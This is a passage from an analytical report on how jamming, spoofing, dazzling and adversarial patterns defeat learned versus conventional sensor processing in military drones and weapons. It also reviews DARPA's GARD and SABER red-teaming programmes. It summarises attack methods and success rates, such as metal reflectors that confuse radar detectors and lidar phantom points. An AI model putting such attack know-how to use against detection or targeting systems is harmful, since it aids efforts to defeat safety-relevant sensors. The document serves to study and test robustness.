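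The confidence threshold can also discard real targets. *Enhancing life jacket detection for maritime search and rescue* reports that correcting the brightness of images changed the detector's confidence even when its detections stayed correct, and recommends a separate threshold for each kind of correction. Dazzled images restored by a network would presumably need their own threshold too. Missing a target may be the safer error for a weapon, but a system that warns of incoming drones has to avoid it.

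A constant-false-alarm-rate radar raises its detection threshold when the measured noise rises, but a fixed threshold on a model's confidence does not adjust for noise. An engagement rule could compensate by blocking an attack, however high the confidence, whenever the noise level or the share of saturated pixels exceeds the range covered in testing. This would stop many attacks based on jammed or dazzled images, but not one based on a false target in a clean image.

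## What learned components change compared with conventional signal processing

Conventional and learned processing differ in several ways, including the use of a radar threshold that adjusts to noise versus a confidence threshold that does not. The table compares conventional and learned processing across the ten cases, in order.

| Case | Channel attacked | Input lost or false | Conventional chain | Learned component | What can reveal the attack | Evidence |
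|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided weapons | GNSS signal | Mostly lost | Falls back on inertial navigation and drifts | Little or none on board | Signal strength | Combat reports |
| Learned flight controller | GNSS signal | False | Leaves its route by about the size of the false shift | May also pass an obstacle on the wrong side | A monitor of one-sided filter errors | Simulation |
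| Lidar detectors | Laser pulses | Both | Probably accepts cruder phantoms, but may keep a thinned-out vehicle | Misses thinned-out vehicles, accepts realistic phantoms | Little; shadow checks raise many false alarms | Simulated attacks on road data, slow road trials |
| Radar target recognition | Radar pulses | Both | Loses weak echoes in noise, accepts a copied pulse | Confuses vehicle types when reflectors stand nearby | Noise level; for a copied pulse, little | Simulation; physical tests on radars without networks |
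| Dazzled cameras | Visible light | Lost, often with a false output | Cannot judge distance or match a template in white areas | Reports nothing or a wrong label | A count of saturated pixels | Laboratory, small field trials |
| Infrared seekers | Infrared light | False (flares) or lost (lasers) | Follows the brighter source or the best match, however poor | Tells flares from aircraft by shape at short range | Colour and shape of the source | Simulation, laboratory |
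| Radio links of attack drones | Control and video radio | Lost | The pilot loses control or the picture | The tracker finishes the attack after the lock | Static in the pilot's goggles | Combat reports, makers' claims |
| Map matching | View of the ground | Lost in cloud or smoke; hard to falsify | Counts agreeing pixels | Compares descriptors that training can adapt to season and light | Poor match scores, disagreement with GNSS | Wreckage, digital tests |
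| Combined sensors | GNSS, lidar, camera | False | The filter gives a drifting GNSS fix too much weight | Accepts false lidar points in line with a real car | A check outside the fusion | Recorded drives, simulation, small physical tests |
| Confidence on jammed input | Any | Both | The threshold follows the noise | Confidence falls by less than accuracy | A separate monitor of noise or image damage | Damaged photographs, recorded sea radar |

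The columns for learned and conventional processing mostly come from different experiments. Almost no published tests compare a learned and a conventional processing chain on the same sensor under the same attack. The flare simulation comes closest because it compared a network with an older statistical classifier, but that classifier presumably learned from examples too.

### What recurs

Learned components help most when an outside signal is lost. A tracker that has locked on can work without a radio link, and a drone that matches the ground to a map can navigate without satellites. Some networks also tolerate badly damaged input. In Zhang and colleagues' ATLAS tests, the best lidar detector still found half of the vehicles after the attack removed 90 percent of the points around them.

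A recurring weakness of learned components is that they fail without raising an alarm, because an object detector outputs the same kind of list of boxes whether the image is clean or dazzled. Conventional processing can also fail this way, so the difference is one of degree. In one simulation, ArduPilot's built-in alarms missed every slow spoofing attack, but its filter already held the raw data that exposed the drift. A neural network usually needs a separate monitor to catch such failures.

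A network also depends on training data that may not include the opponent's methods. In a RAND study by Zhang and colleagues (unrelated to ATLAS), the team trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added the simulated echo of a 30-centimetre metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score on attacked vehicles to 56, but the team tested it only against a reflector in the same central position, and an opponent could move the reflector.

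The last recurring problem is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose a paint pattern defeats a detector in 30 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, three drones sent at the same vehicle all fail 2.7 percent of the time. If the pattern always works on 30 percent of vehicles and never on the rest, all three fail 30 percent of the time. Conventional weapons also share faults, because every Excalibur shell has the same kind of receiver. But a jammer has to be within range of each shell, whereas an opponent can copy a pattern onto any number of vehicles.

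Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. The RAND team trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the network could alter the images so that accuracy fell to 8 percent. An attacker who had to guess the design and collect his own training data still reduced it to 18 percent. The team also tried keeping spare models, each trained on a third of the data, to replace a stolen one. These were weaker, and the same uninformed attack cut their accuracy to 10–12 percent, about what random guessing would achieve. All of these attacks edited the pixels directly, which an opponent without access to the computer cannot do.

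### The case that learning changes little

Armed forces deceived sensors, often by simple means, long before neural networks processed the data. A flare costs far less than a pattern computed to fool a neural network, and using a flare requires no knowledge of the seeker's software. Jamming GPS with noise works whether a conventional filter or a learned policy uses the position.

For imaging radar, the RAND team makes the most careful case that learned recognition does not seem to add a weakness that an opponent would exploit in practice. A transmitter that copies the radar's pulses can put noise or false objects anywhere in the picture, and could fool people as well as software. An opponent who has one has no reason to limit himself to a subtle pattern that fools only a network. The team did not test such transmitters, though, and says they would have to track the radar very accurately.

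Its field test also supports the sceptical view. Patterns computed with full knowledge of three detectors reduced detection of a Jeep to nearly zero when added digitally. When the team printed the patterns, put them on the Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patterns stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve them. An attack drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in little more than a second, and it has typically locked on long before then.

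The team adds that even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames would let a detector find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure assumes failures are spread evenly over time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, an attacker with access to the computer will often find a cyber attack on the AI part of a system more practical than computed perturbations.

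These arguments are limited because RAND studied only hiding. A learned component can also create a vulnerability that its conventional predecessor lacked. In the simulated attack with four reflectors around a vehicle, most of the effect came from fitting the reflectors' positions to the network. A conventional classifier might have a similar weakness, but the simulation did not include one.

The sides also differ on how easily an army can repair a learned component. The RAND team says that once an attack is detected, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. CSET's *Hacking AI* warns that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning the way they patch ordinary software, so the weaknesses persist. Both can be true, because retraining may stop one attack pattern but leave the network open to others.

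Noticing an attack is probably harder than responding to it. The RAND team compares the problem with radio and radar in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that quickly recognised that a device had been defeated and replaced it. The team estimates that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but that the time needed to notice the attack varies widely, depending on luck and on how often people check the results. An attack drone does not return, and its operator may lose the picture before impact, so an army may see only a falling hit rate, which could have several causes.

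### Sensor or learning

A drone that replaces satellite navigation with a camera and a neural network changes two things at once. The table separates them.

| | Conventional processing | Learned processing |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | Guided shells and bombs | A flight policy that receives the GNSS position |
| Camera | Tomahawk's scene matcher, template trackers | Place recognition, vehicle detectors |

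GNSS jamming affects both systems in the top row and neither in the bottom row, so the immunity comes from the camera. Tomahawk had this immunity in the 1980s without a neural network. The camera also makes a system vulnerable to smoke, darkness and lasers, whether it uses a template tracker or a learned detector.

Comparing learned and conventional systems that use the same sensor shows what learning changes. In a drone that navigates by GNSS, replacing a conventional path-follower with a learned policy leaves the drone just as exposed to false positions but makes its response to them harder to predict. In a camera-based system, a network can be trained to recognise a place in another season or a tank from another side, but an attacker can compute patterns designed to fool it, and its rate of false matches is harder to predict.

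In Ukraine, steering in the last part of the flight has also moved from the pilot to the drone. This removes the need for a radio link during that stage, but a simple tracker with no training would do the same. A fibre-optic cable also protects the link from jamming, with a human pilot and no learning. The claimed rise in hit rates with AI guidance combines the effect of moving the steering with the effects of learning. Flying two trackers on the same drone, one that matches stored pixels and one that uses a neural network, would show how much the network adds.

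In lidar spoofing, the detector determines whether a cluster of false points has to resemble a car to be mistaken for one. Flooding the receiver, however, exploits a weakness of the sensor, and retraining the network cannot recover points that the sensor never recorded.

### GARD

The US military research agency DARPA launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios instead of simplistic robustness scores.

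GARD published much of its work. Its Armory testbed lets researchers change a scenario and check whether a defence still holds across a range of attacks, according to DARPA (2021). The programme also worked to improve the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD, and released APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches meant to fool object detectors. Another collection contains sample defences that researchers can use to practise their evaluations. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office by March 2024.

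These tools address attacks on models. DARPA's summary does not mention jammed receivers, dazzled cameras, or any weapon on which the defences were tested. APRICOT is the most relevant release because its patches were photographed with a real camera.

### SABER

The DARPA program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to test whole vehicles. DARPA's *SABER* says that adversarial attacks have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, so the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says this is because researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model. SABER's red team, a group that imitates an opponent, will attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one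 to three years.

The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). His team also plans to attack the surroundings, sensors, data links and training data.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors, describes two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle that may carry optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar sensors. In the other, it tries to make a drone with a camera, and possibly a thermal sensor, fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Average speed and mission success are better measures than a classifier's accuracy because they reflect only errors that affect what the vehicle does.

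The red team's own score is

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.3, C at 0.2 and equal weights, R is 3. If the team then halves its time and cost, R rises to 4, although the vehicle is no easier to stop. That alone would exceed the 20 percent improvement that DARPA wants by the third experiment. A rising R therefore does not mean that the vehicle has become more vulnerable, and readers would need P separately.

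The presentation lists mission failure rate as the drone's performance measure under attack. If P were simply that rate, a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the team's score, so DARPA presumably converts the rate first.

SABER excludes traditional electronic warfare and considers jamming only as a way to cause an error in the AI. According to the presentation, it tests whether a red team with specialised tools assesses these systems better than a team without them. The plan includes no attack on a conventional vehicle for comparison, so even complete results would not show whether the learned one is more exposed.

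DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will work with four levels of access to the target, from full knowledge to almost none, and will vary how noticeable its attacks are. One questioner assumed the ground vehicle was RACER, DARPA's off-road driving project, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that RACER can drive without GPS and finished its final tests by January 2026.

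DARPA expected to start SABER in November 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of the award notice, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin starting 1 February. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that BAE Systems received $3.9 million that month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests. If the two-year program began in February with four months of preparation, the ground exercise would fall between June 2026 and early 2027, and the drone exercise would last until late 2027.

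As of late 2026, DARPA has published the aims, measures and schedule, but apparently not the test results, the names of the tested systems, their undisturbed performance or the weights in the formula. Much of this may stay unpublished, because the exercises require a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### What a test should vary

Accuracy on clean data is a poor substitute for testing a model against attacks, because higher accuracy can go with more robustness to one attack and less to another, as it did for removal and injection attacks in ATLAS.

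Testing only with weak attacks can hide differences between systems. Phantoms that moved with the car fooled the nine ATLAS detectors 7 to 14 percent of the time with 100 to 200 false points, depending on the detector. With 500 to 1,000 points, the range was 10 to 39 percent.

Timing matters too, because many systems combine successive measurements. A four-frame detector missed about 47 percent of the targeted vehicles when the attack removed points from only the newest frame, and about 90 percent after four attacked frames. For navigation, a test should start some attacks when the filter's estimate is uncertain, because a false position did the most damage to Baidu's system then.

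Testers should attack each sensor separately and then together, and repeat the runs with unshaped noise of the same power as the attack. They should also run a conventional processing chain on the same recordings. Without these controls, testers cannot tell whether a failure came from the sensor, the network or too little signal.

The opponent's adaptation is the hardest thing to include in a test. RAND's radar detector recovered after retraining, but the attacker had no chance to respond. SABER's red team will improve its attacks from one experiment to the next and share its findings with the vehicles' developers, but the programme does not cover making the vehicles more robust. A fuller test would let both sides change their systems in turn and record the result after each change.

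This testing requires many runs, and each SABER event lasts about a week. Suppose a drone completes 8 of 10 missions undisturbed and 5 of 10 under attack. Even if the attack had no effect, a gap at least that large in the attacker's favour would occur by chance about one time in six. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends adding attacks on the AI to the US Air Force's ordinary cybersecurity tests, but accepts that no test programme can cover every possibility. Testers therefore have to choose which attacks to try, and those an opponent already uses at the front are a sensible place to start.
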